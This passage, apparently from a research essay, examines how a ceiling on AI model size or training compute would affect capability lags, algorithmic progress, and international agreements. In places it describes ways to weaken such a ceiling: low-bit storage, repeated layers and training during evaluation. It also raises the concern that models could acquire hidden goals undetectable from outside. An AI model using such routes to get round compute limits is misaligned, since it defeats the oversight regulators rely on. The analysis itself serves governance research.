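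Real small models did about twice as well as the estimate, or better. Some of the difference may come from error in the calculation, which converts parameters to loss, loss to equivalent compute, and equivalent compute to capability. Tuning to benchmarks and help from larger models probably explain some of it too. The formula also leaves out reasoning training, which raised test scores quickly in 2024 and 2025 without larger models.

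### The falling size needed for a given score

A single lag doesn't show how the performance lost to a fixed limit changes over time. Puri (2026), who is mainly concerned about people misusing models that run on ordinary hardware, studied this in *Small models, big threats* using more than 5,000 open models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. He averaged each model's scores on the six tests that Zhang and colleagues used. At each date, he found all the models above a given average and took the 25th percentile of their sizes. By this measure, the size needed for an average of 35% fell about tenfold in a year. He found similar trends on each individual test.

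The measure behind the tenfold annual change has weaknesses. It depends on which sizes of model people upload, so a wave of small fine-tuned models could lower it even if nobody found a better method. The highest average on the leaderboard was 52%, so the trend describes moderately capable models. Puri also acknowledges that some developers may have overfitted their models to the tests.

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, had already proposed a similar trend. They define a model's capability density as

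ρ = N̂ / N

where N is the model's actual size and N̂ is the size that a reference model would need to get the same score. To find N̂, they trained small reference models with 5 million to 0.8 billion parameters and fitted a scaling law to their loss on the answers to test questions. They then used larger open models to convert loss into scores.

The researchers applied this to 29 open base models and five tests, four of which measure reasoning or programming. The highest density at each date followed

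ln ρ = A × t + B

with A at about 0.007 per day, so density doubled every 3.3 months. MiniCPM-1-2.4B, for example, roughly matched Mistral-7B four months later with 35% of the parameters. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, cites a later version of the law with a doubling time of about 3.5 months, and Puri's tenfold fall in a year works out at 3.6.

Some of the growth in density comes from longer training, because the reference model always gets 1 trillion tokens. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, a 10-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens predicts as well as a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion, so its density is 3.2 without any improvement in method. Unlimited text would raise its density to 8.8 at most. At one doubling every 3.5 months, density would grow from 1 to 8.8 in 11 months. Any growth beyond that has to come from better methods, better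 data, stronger teacher models or tuning to the tests.

The growth in density may also depend on rising compute. Using a simplified model of learning, Zhang (2025), in *A Generalized Spectral Framework to Expain Neural Scaling and Compression Dynamics*, derives that density rises as a power of training compute, so exponential growth in compute produces exponential growth in density. If this holds for language models, a ceiling on compute would slow the growth described by the densing law, but a ceiling on size alone would not.

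### Stored facts

Li argues that the densing law doesn't apply to factual knowledge. To test this, he wrote 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity and kept 1,311 after removing faulty ones. Questions in the hard tiers ask for facts such as the year a minor bridge opened, or a little-known computer scientist's research field and one of their papers.

Li first fitted accuracy to size for 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added 15.9 percentage points (R² = 0.91). The fitted line gives about 40% for a 10-billion-parameter model and 72% for one with 1 trillion. GPT-5.5 answered 83% correctly, so a model limited to 10 billion parameters would score about 43 points below it.

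For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted accuracy better than active parameters did (R² of 0.67 compared with 0.41). Limiting only active parameters would therefore reduce factual knowledge much less than limiting total parameters.

He then added release dates, using 100 open models from September 2023 to June 2026:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × log₁₀ N + β₂ × months

Here β₂ is the monthly gain at a fixed size. If effective size doubled every 3.5 months, β₂ would be about 0.0129, or 1.3 percentage points a month. The fitted value was 0.0013, with a 95% interval from −0.0004 to 0.0033, so it was indistinguishable from zero. Even the top of that interval corresponds to knowledge per parameter growing 1.8-fold a year, compared with about elevenfold under the densing law.

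Li ran the same kind of fit on the scores that companies publish for standard tests:

| Test | Models | Gain at a fixed size (points per month) |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.82 |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.58 |
| Li's questions | 100 | 0.13 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.03 |

The gains are largest on the test that depends most on reasoning and close to zero on the two that depend almost entirely on memory. The SimpleQA result is based on only ten models, but it uses questions that Li didn't write.

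Li's result limits what the densing law covers. He calls the result a falsification of the law, which seems too strong, because Xiao and colleagues fitted the law mostly to reasoning and programming tests, and Li agrees that it holds for those.

Refusals are a more serious problem for the result because Li gives no credit when a model declines to answer. If newer models decline more often, the score would understate any gain in knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions in the fifth tier, compared with 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The fit over time uses only open models, but some of the newer ones may also refuse more often.

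Li's choice of questions may also exaggerate the effect of size. He used six models of increasing capability to sort the questions into tiers, and dropped any question that a stronger model got wrong and a weaker one got right. This removes ambiguous questions, but it also favours questions on which size matters.

Sturb and LawrenceC checked an earlier version in the post *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026). In response, Li simplified the scoring and removed ambiguous questions. One commenter asked whether a small model distilled from a large one might appear larger than it is. Another replied that a distilled model and a sufficiently over-trained one of the same size should know about the same amount, because neither has more room to memorize. This agrees with the earlier finding that a teacher model doesn't lower the size floor.

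### Why reasoning improves at a fixed size

As in the earlier maze example, a general procedure takes little space for the number of cases it covers. A model that learns long multiplication no longer needs to store each product separately. With better training data and methods, a model of the same size can learn more procedures like this, or learn them more compactly. Written reasoning lets it apply them one step at a time.

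Most facts can't be deduced from other facts. A model that knows only that a university opened between 1500 and 2025 needs about 9 more bits to store the exact year, and better reasoning can't supply them. Studies that Li cites put the storage capacity of language models at about 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so a 10-billion-parameter model could hold at most 2.5 to 5 gigabytes of facts.

Reasoning before answering also helped little on Li's questions. Across 30 pairs of models with and without reasoning, it raised accuracy by an average of 2.3 points, and the benefit disappeared in the most obscure tier. Looking facts up recovers much more accuracy, as long as the document store contains them.

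Real parameters don't divide neatly between facts and procedures, but the distinction is a problem for the safety case because internal search is a procedure. If better training keeps fitting more procedures into the same number of parameters, a model size that is too small for a learned optimizer today may be large enough in a few years. The ceiling would still limit factual knowledge but give less protection, so a regulator would have to lower it or test new models regularly.

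### A contest with a hard ceiling

OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes a more direct test of a ceiling, a contest the company ran from March 18 to April 30, 2026. Each entry had to fit its parameters and training code into 16 megabytes and finish training in ten minutes on eight H100 chips. Everyone used the same web text, FineWeb. More than 1,000 people made over 2,000 submissions.

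OpenAI's starting model had a loss of 1.2244 bits per byte. In *Parameter Golf*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) report that the best verified score by the deadline was 1.058, which is 13.6% lower. OpenAI later accepted an entry that scored 1.057.

| Period | Score (bits per byte) | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| March 18–23 | 1.224 to 1.12 | Better evaluation, fewer bits per parameter, averaging of parameters over training |
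| March 23–April 22 | 1.12 to 1.064 | Larger vocabulary, repeated layers, a better optimizer |
| April 23–30 | 1.064 to 1.058 | Mixing in word-sequence statistics, further training during the test |

About 63% of the improvement came in the first five days, much of it from fixing a deliberately simple starting model. The largest single change to evaluation was to score text in overlapping blocks, which left the model itself unchanged. The starting code had used separate blocks of 1,024 tokens, so the model had almost no context for the first tokens of each block. Overlapping the blocks gave every scored token at least 960 tokens of context and lowered the score by 0.032.

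Storing each parameter in 6 bits instead of 8 freed about 4 megabytes, which entrants used to widen the layers and add two more. Using only 1 bit or three possible values per parameter lost more accuracy than the freed space could recover.

Paudel and Sheshappanavar also compared entries with and without each technique. Most techniques looked useful across the entire contest but made little difference among the 429 strongest entries, because they had become standard by the time scores were low. The clearest exception was mixing the model's predictions with those of an n-gram model, which counts how often each short sequence is followed by each possible continuation. Among the strongest entries, those using one version of this scored 0.080 lower on average. Only 28 submissions in total used it, and the comparison doesn't control for other differences between entries.

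At four bytes per token, the total improvement is about 0.46 nats per token, three times the 0.145 nats given up by limiting a model to 10 billion parameters. This comparison doesn't show that better methods could close that 0.145-nat gap, because a tiny model has far more reducible loss and an unlimited rival could use many of the same techniques. A 10-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per parameter is also 1,250 times the size of a contest entry. Still, the contest suggests that the first attempts under a new limit will fall well short of what the limit allows, and that progress will then slow.

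Several successful techniques would also weaken a limit meant for safety. Storing each parameter in fewer bits fits more parameters into the same file. Running the same layers repeatedly exploits the depth loophole described earlier. Training on the test text during evaluation changes the parameters after the permitted training is over. A regulator who limited only file size and initial training time would allow all of these.

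### Borrowed progress

Commercial small models depend on larger ones, so their lag behind those models understates the performance that would be lost if every developer obeyed a limit. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the model under 10 billion parameters that matched GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro, was trained on solutions written by the much larger R1. Developers also use large models to write and select training text and to grade answers during reinforcement learning. Under a universal limit, they would have to improve small models by other means.

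Li's data contain some signs of this borrowing. When two independently trained models both get an obscure question wrong, they almost never give the same wrong answer. But Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 gave the same wrong answer as each of GPT-4o, Llama-3-70B, Mistral and Qwen-Max on 36% to 50% of the questions both models got wrong. Li considers this consistent with heavy training on text from several other models, though such overlaps aren't proof of where the text came from.

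Parameter Golf mostly avoids this problem because everyone trained on the same web text. But OpenAI says the vast majority of entrants mentioned using AI coding agents, so people still had help from unlimited models in finding better methods for the limited ones.

Teachers may contribute less than this suggests. Xiao and colleagues found that shrinking a large model through distillation or pruning, which removes parts of a trained network, usually produced a small model with lower density than the original. But they compared the small model with its larger parent. Measuring what a teacher adds would require comparing it with a model of the same size trained without a teacher.

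Another bias makes the lag overstate the performance given up. Companies put much of their effort into their largest models. Under a universal ceiling, they would have to put all of it into small ones and would probably find improvements that nobody has had much reason to look for. It's unclear how far this would offset the loss of larger teacher models.

The lag of 6 to 12 months is therefore most relevant to a developer who is alone in adopting a limit and can keep learning from everyone else's larger models. If every developer adopts a 10-billion-parameter limit, the calculated lag of 21 to 36 months is a better starting point, because the calculation assumes there is no larger model to learn from. The lag is then relative to where the frontier would have been without the limit.

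The table below shows how much a 10-billion-parameter limit reduces different kinds of ability. The measured figures come from models that may have benefited from larger ones. The figure for long tasks comes from applying the earlier relationship between capability and time horizon to a loss of 1.3 units, and could easily be several times too high or too low.

| Kind of ability | Cost of the limit | Change over time at a fixed size |
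|---|---|---|
| Predicting ordinary text | 0.14 to 0.18 nats per token (calculated) | Improves with better methods, most of which also help larger models |
| Science questions that need reasoning | About 6 months behind the frontier on GPQA Diamond in 2025 | About 2 points a month |
| Broad academic questions | About 12 months behind on MMLU-Pro in 2025 | About 0.8 points a month |
| Open-ended answers that users vote on | At least 18 months behind on LMArena in late 2024 | Not measured |
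| Obscure facts | About 40% correct, compared with 83% for GPT-5.5 | Little or none |
| Long tasks | Time horizon roughly 1/130 as long (calculated) | Not measured |

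## Whether a limited system stays competitive as the frontier grows

The lags measured so far are between small models and the frontier at a particular date. If a model's limits stay fixed while the largest training runs keep growing about fivefold a year, whether it stays competitive will depend on how quickly the returns to extra compute diminish and how far better methods can improve performance with a fixed amount of compute.

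### Why the gap in loss is bounded

A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP has 0.143 nats of reducible loss, so a larger rival can lead it by at most that much. Today's frontier models already lead by about two thirds of this, and further growth can add only about 0.05 nats.

| Frontier compute relative to the ceiling | Gap in loss (nats) | Share of the largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| 500 times | 0.095 | 67% |
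| 5,000 times | 0.112 | 78% |
| 50,000 times | 0.122 | 85% |
| Unlimited | 0.143 | 100% |

If the frontier grows fivefold a year, it would go from 500 to 50,000 times the ceiling in less than three years and gain only another 0.027 nats. That is still about the difference the formula predicts between Gopher and Chinchilla.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, make the stronger claim that the gap eventually shrinks. They imagine two developers who both start by spending $1,000 on a model, enough for about 10²⁰ FLOP. The "meek" developer never raises its budget, while the other multiplies its budget by about 3.6 every year. Cheaper hardware gives both developers 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year. Better methods make that compute go 2.8 times as far, a figure they take from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a study of hundreds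 of past models. After t years the gap is

A × C₀^−α × [(1.4 × 2.8)^−αt − (1.4 × 2.8 × 3.6)^−αt]

where C₀ is the starting compute, A is 1070 and α is 0.155. Both terms in the brackets shrink towards zero, so their difference must too. With these constants the gap peaks at 0.20 nats after a little over three years, then falls to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. The older scaling law from Kaplan's team moves the peak to about ten years.

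A ceiling in FLOP is more restrictive than a fixed budget in dollars, because a developer who isn't allowed to use more operations can benefit from better methods but not from cheaper chips. Suppose methods improve threefold a year for everyone while the frontier's compute grows fivefold a year. By the refitted formula, the gap between a model held at 10²⁴ FLOP and the frontier then falls from 0.095 nats to 0.05 after five years and 0.02 after ten. If methods stopped improving, the gap would rise towards a limit of 0.143 nats.

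Gundlach and colleagues also ask how much text an ideal judge would need to tell which of two models predicts better. For 95% confidence, the number of tokens needed is about 2.65 divided by the gap in nats. The judge therefore needs more text as the gap shrinks, which they take as a sign that the models become hard to tell apart. But a gap of 0.095 nats takes only 28 tokens to detect, about a sentence, so a bounded gap can still be noticeable.

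Their evidence from real models is mixed. On MMLU-Pro, models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens had nearly caught up with the best models by 2025. When they grouped models by number of parameters, which is closer to a limit on size, the gap with the best models looked constant or growing, though they call those data inconclusive. They are also unsure whether their argument covers reinforcement learning and synthetic data. The argument assumes every model is learning to predict the same fixed body of human text, but a model trained with reinforcement learning can learn things that aren't in that text.

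### Why the gap in capability can keep growing

Ho and colleagues' capability index rises with the logarithm of compute and has no upper limit, so the bounded-gap argument doesn't apply to it. All three researchers who made the meek-models argument have since co-written a paper on when it fails, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). It considers two developers whose compute grows exponentially at different rates, and proves that their scores converge on any performance measure with an upper bound. On an unbounded measure that grows smoothly, their scores converge only if the measure rises more slowly than ln(ln C), where C is compute.

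The double logarithm comes from exponential growth. If one developer's compute grows as aᵗ and the other's as bᵗ, the logarithms are t × ln a and t × ln b, and the gap between them widens every year. The two developers therefore diverge on a measure that rises with ln C. Taking the logarithm again makes the difference constant.

If better methods help the model under the ceiling and the frontier model equally, they don't change the gap between them. The frontier's fivefold growth in compute then adds roughly 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27 units, to its lead each year, which is about 6.5 points on Epoch AI's scale. The ratio between the two models' time horizons grows 2.7-fold a year, from 47 now to more than 900 in three years. These estimates extrapolate the Llama slope and the link between capability and time horizon well beyond the data behind them, but whether the lead grows doesn't depend on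 the exact slope.

So the gap in loss between two models could shrink while the gap in time horizon grows rapidly. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with two software engineers. One checks an AI's code every few hours and wants each piece to be right. Once the limited model gets 99% of the pieces right, a larger model can improve on it by at most one percentage point. The other engineer wants to hand over the longest possible task. Halving the error rate doubles the length of task the model can handle, no matter how low the error rate already is.

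They add that even where convergence is certain in the long run, the frontier may pull ahead first, and convergence could take a long time. They also say that divergence doesn't require compute to grow exponentially, because growth as a power of time gives the same result. But much slower growth could change the outcome, and the gap in compute might itself shrink if revenue stopped rising fast enough to pay for larger training runs.

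### Estimates of algorithmic progress

A model under a fixed ceiling can improve only through algorithmic progress. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train now will take a third of that next year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of the annual efficiency gain that range from 3-fold to 60-fold.

Estimates of how quickly training requirements fall differ partly because they hold different measures of performance constant. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. It also notes that a fuller account would include performance on tasks. Estimates based on test scores tend to be higher because they also include gains from post-training, which loss on ordinary text mostly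 doesn't reflect.

Converting scores into compute adds more uncertainty. Ho and colleagues first estimate Δb, the capability that frontier models gain in a year beyond what their extra compute explains. The annual saving in compute is then

e^(Δb/k)

where k is the slope of capability against the logarithm of compute. Their central values are 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, which give about 6 times a year. But k is in the denominator of an exponent, so small errors in it matter enormously. The Llama 2 models, with a k of 0.20, imply about 4 times a year, while the Llama 3.1 models, with a k of 0.12, imply about 20. The full range is from 1 to 50. The answer also depends on which models count as the frontier: following the models that get the most from their compute, rather than the most capable ones, raises the central estimate to 9.

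Epoch AI's current table of capability scores allows a cruder check. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 and took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Kimi K2.5, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scored 148 with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the average Llama slope, gaining 22 points with 28% of the compute implies that training methods became about 11 times more compute-efficient each year. The Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 slopes give 8 and 24 times. All three figures count anything K2.5 learned from larger models as progress in method.

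### How long a limited model takes to catch up

If methods improve by a factor g each year and the limited model gets the full benefit, it needs ln 500 / ln g years to make up a 500-fold gap in compute and match today's frontier, but the frontier advances in the meantime.

The current lag is shorter than that, because the frontier reached its present level through both better methods and a fivefold increase in compute each year. It passed the limited model's present level about ln 500 / (ln g + ln 5) years ago. While the frontier's compute keeps growing at that rate, the lag grows by ln 5 / (ln g + ln 5) years each year.

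| Algorithmic progress per year | Time to match today's frontier (years) | Lag now (years) | Growth in the lag (months per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 5.7 | 2.3 | 7.1 |
| 6 times | 3.5 | 1.8 | 5.7 |
| 16 times | 2.2 | 1.4 | 4.4 |
| 60 times | 1.5 | 1.1 | 3.4 |

With sixfold progress a year, for example, the lag would grow from 1.8 years to 4.2 over the next five years. Faster progress slows this growth but can't stop it. Uncertainty about the frontier's compute matters less than uncertainty about progress. With threefold progress a year, a 250-fold gap takes 5.0 years to close and a 2,500-fold gap takes 7.1.

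The model trained with the most compute isn't necessarily the most capable, though. In the same table, GPT-5 scores 150 and Grok 4 scores 147, although Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about an eighth of Grok 4's compute. Epoch AI labels both compute figures speculative. If GPT-5 is the model to match, the compute gap is 66-fold, and closing it takes 3.8 years at a threefold gain per year or 2.3 years at a sixfold gain.

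Developers with less compute have recently done better than this arithmetic implies. According to Epoch AI, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points since January 2026. K2.5 came out only six months after Grok 4 and scored slightly higher with about 1/86 of the estimated compute. At a rate of 6 times a year, an 86-fold gap should mean a lag of about 16 months. However, K2.5's developers could study larger models and perhaps train on their outputs, and they still used almost six times the compute that a 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling would allow.

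### Whether smaller models share the gains

The lag calculation assumes that better methods help a model at the ceiling as much as they help the frontier. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found reasons to doubt this. They took a small modern transformer, swapped its components one at a time for older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most swaps raised the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The newer components and the switch from the LSTM, an older recurrent design, together reduced compute 7.9-fold, whereas multiplying their separate savings gives 21.7-fold. Adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better tokenizers brought the total to about 76-fold. The 2024 study of past models estimated a 22,000-fold saving for 2012 to 2023.

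They attribute this to some methods saving more compute at larger scale. When they trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, the transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at a loss that tiny models can reach to 29-fold at a lower loss. The total saving is 3,360-fold when extrapolated to about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute of a typical notable model in 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that saving comes from two scale-dependent changes, the move to transformers and the switch from Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's.

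If this is right, large developers have gained far more from research than small ones. But the largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation is sensitive to the measured slope for LSTMs. *Algorithmic progress in language models* also tested for changes in the scaling exponents and found that they contributed negligibly. A training run at the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would also use about 77 times as much compute as the 2023 models in the extrapolation, so a developer at that ceiling would keep every gain that Gundlach's team counted.

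A future method that helps only well above 10²⁴ FLOP could hurt a limited developer, and frontier developers have strong reasons to look for such methods. If a model at the ceiling improved only twofold a year as a result, it would need nine years to match today's frontier.

A ceiling on size may be worse in this respect. Cunningham and colleagues note that the 2024 study attributes most progress to methods that act like extra data. But extra data could improve a 10-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens by only 0.03 nats. Such a small remaining gain fits the lack of progress on obscure facts at a fixed size but not the rapid gains on reasoning tests, so better methods must do more than act like extra data.

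### How progress erodes a fixed ceiling

The progress that makes a limited model competitive also undermines the ceiling, because a capability dangerous enough to forbid at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is no safer when a developer reaches it with 10²⁴. Ho and colleagues estimate that capability at a fixed amount of compute rises by about 0.3 units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5). The ceiling currently lowers capability by about 1.04 units, so a permitted model would match today's frontier in about three and a half years, or anywhere from two to ten.

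K2.5 took 5.8 times as much training compute as the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP allows. If the compute needed to match a given model falls by a factor of 3 each year, a developer could train K2.5's equal within the ceiling about 19 months after its release, or after about 12 months if it falls by a factor of 6. K2.5 is already far more capable than GPT-4, which took over 20 times as much compute as the ceiling allows.

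Barnett, who works at MIRI, considers this one of the main ways governments could lose the option of restraining AI. A regulator can respond by lowering the threshold. To keep blocking the models that a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP blocks now, the regulator would have to lower it below 10²² FLOP after about 4.2 years at a rate of 3× per year, 2.6 years at 6× and 1.1 years at 60×. The MIRI draft requires no permission for training runs below 10²² FLOP.

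At some point the regulator can also no longer monitor the training. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that the draft leaves unmonitored, would need about two years at peak speed for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. After 2.3 years of algorithmic progress that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3 each year, or 1.4 years at a factor of 6, the same cluster could train an equally capable model in two months. Barnett expects limits on compute to become unworkable if this continues until one consumer graphics card is enough, and he considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse. He therefore wants governments to act early and to restrict research into general capabilities as well as training.

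Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson expect much the same erosion but are more doubtful about thresholds. They argue that limiting total compute may not stop frontier capability from spreading everywhere, and that regulators may have to turn to data, algorithms and research breakthroughs. They do see value in the years before it spreads, when a few organizations could study powerful models and develop safety procedures, so the value of a ceiling would depend on how people use the extra time it provides.

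Restricting research is the weakest part of Barnett's plan, as he partly concedes. Few people can advance the frontier, so they are easier to track, for example through regular interviews. But governments may not let foreign inspectors into classified programmes, and interviews with human researchers would achieve little once AI systems can do the research.

If a ceiling is meant to prevent learned optimizers, rising test scores under it wouldn't prove that it had failed, because a predictor could become more capable without acquiring goals. But nobody can yet tell from the outside whether an improved predictor has acquired them, so the regulator would face the same pressure to lower the limit.

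### Whether a ceiling would slow research

A limit on compute would lose its effect more slowly if it also slowed the discovery of better methods. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, looked for evidence of this in 36 pretraining innovations used by the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, he added up the compute used in the original publication's experiments. About half would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or on no more than eight H100s. Nine needed almost no compute, mostly because they were faster ways to do the same calculation.

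Gundlach's team considers the transformer the innovation most dependent on scale, but the experiments that introduced it took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, one 25,000th of the ceiling. The team still argues that a limit on training could keep anyone from noticing a future method that helps only at large scale, because it may look unimpressive in small experiments.

Barnett's count probably understates the compute that research needs. It leaves out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and closed laboratories' unpublished work, and it gives a minor improvement the same weight as the transformer. On the other hand, researchers short of compute would use it more carefully and might turn to methods that suit small models. The limits he considers would also be stricter than a ceiling on each training run, because they cover all of a researcher's experiments together.

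The compute needed for innovations has also been growing, rising about 2.5-fold a year among those that needed a significant amount. If that continues, the median will reach 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, and a compute limit at that level may start to slow research. For now, Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

An unlimited rival may also begin to discover methods faster than a limited developer. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress would accelerate without more researchers or compute if each one-point rise on Epoch AI's capability index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the gain at 9% for the period since coding agents appeared, and they think it is increasing. A developer whose own models are too weak to help much would then depend on buying access to a rival's models or waiting for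 the rival's methods to leak. Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that secret methods would slow the convergence they describe, but they expect bounded measures to converge eventually as long as some progress is shared.

### A ceiling for one developer, one country or everyone

A developer that adopts a ceiling alone gives up the most performance relative to its rivals, though it can keep using their larger models to improve its own, as developers of small models do today. Its ceiling has little effect on what other companies build, so the main benefit is the safety of its own systems.

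A country that limits its own developers faces the objection that a foreign rival will overtake it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this with a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research at speed a, and by copying, which closes a fraction δ of the gap G each month. If the leader stops, then in the simplest version of the model the follower catches up after

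(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

months. Copying becomes less useful as the gap closes, so catching up takes longer than six months. In Gan's main calibration it takes 12, with copying responsible for 81% of the follower's progress at the start.

A leader that only slows down keeps its lead if it advances at least as fast as the follower would through its own research alone. In this calibration, that pace is only 13% of the leader's full pace at the same capability. A ceiling that froze training compute at its present level might still let the leader advance that fast. Ho and colleagues estimate that the frontier advances about 0.55 units a year, and better methods alone would supply roughly 0.3 of that.

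With a ceiling at 1/500 of the frontier, the country's new models wouldn't surpass its existing ones for 1.5 to 5.7 years, so its progress would effectively stop. Even the shortest wait is longer than the 12 months that Gan's follower needs. By these numbers, a country that adopted a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP while others did not would lose its lead.

If both countries stop, neither falls behind, but each could gain by cheating. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for mutual restraint, 1.0 for a race and 3.2 for a secret advance that succeeds. If inspectors discover violations at a rate of m per month and the other country has w months in which to respond, restraint pays only if

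m ≥ (1/w) × ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] = 0.383/w

Monitoring must also cost less than the 1.5 each country gains from restraint. With Gan's assumed costs, m can't exceed 0.056, so the agreement needs a response window of at least 6.9 months.

That window shrinks during the pause. Gan assumes that each country's stock of compute keeps doubling every six months, so a cheater could catch up in 12 months at the start, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. Cooperation stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

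These dates illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan says no evidence guides the values he assigns to national survival and control, and most of the technical inputs come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The mechanism does apply to current proposals, such as the group's Plan A, in which the United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. That five-year pause is more than three times as long as Gan's central case can support, so it would need cheaper monitoring, faster responses or slower growth in chips. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for companies to coordinate the pace of frontier development and for governments to cooperate on it. This would also require a way for each side to trust the other.

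If everyone obeys a ceiling, nobody has new, larger models to learn from. Progress under the ceiling would probably slow, so the limited systems would be less useful and the ceiling would last longer.

### When second place is enough

Whether the growing lag matters depends on the job. Some jobs have a fixed standard, and a limited model that meets it loses little by being behind. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of chess. The best programs may keep improving for a long time, but an ordinary smartphone can already beat the world champion, and someone who only wants to beat human players needs nothing stronger. Translating a manual or checking a contract for missing clauses is probably similar. Methods improve every year, so models held to the same limits will meet more of these standards over time.

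In other jobs, only the best system is rewarded. If a government gives a contract to the highest-scoring system, a limited developer loses it even if its system scores only slightly lower. In contests between systems, the weaker one sometimes wins, but it can still lose most of the time. In one common model of games, a player's chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. If strength rose with the square root of compute, a system with 1/500 of its opponent's compute would win about 4% of the time. Better methods that doubled both systems' strength would leave this figure unchanged.

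In security, a limited model's usefulness depends partly on a fixed standard and partly on what other models can do. A model that reliably finds the known kinds of flaw in a program is useful whatever other models exist, but a defender also has to cope with attackers who may be using unlimited models. Harmful uses can have fixed standards too. If a model needs only a certain level of skill to guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, keeping it a few years behind the frontier delays the danger but doesn't remove it.

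Helping with alignment research, the use Hubinger had in mind, is harder to classify. The standards for reviewing proofs, writing experiments and summarizing earlier work are fairly stable, and a predictor at 10²⁴ FLOP might meet many of them within a few years. But finding hidden flaws in the newest frontier models gets harder as those models improve. A limited predictor would be most useful for that work if the frontier stopped advancing, or if researchers found oversight methods that let a weaker system check a stronger one.
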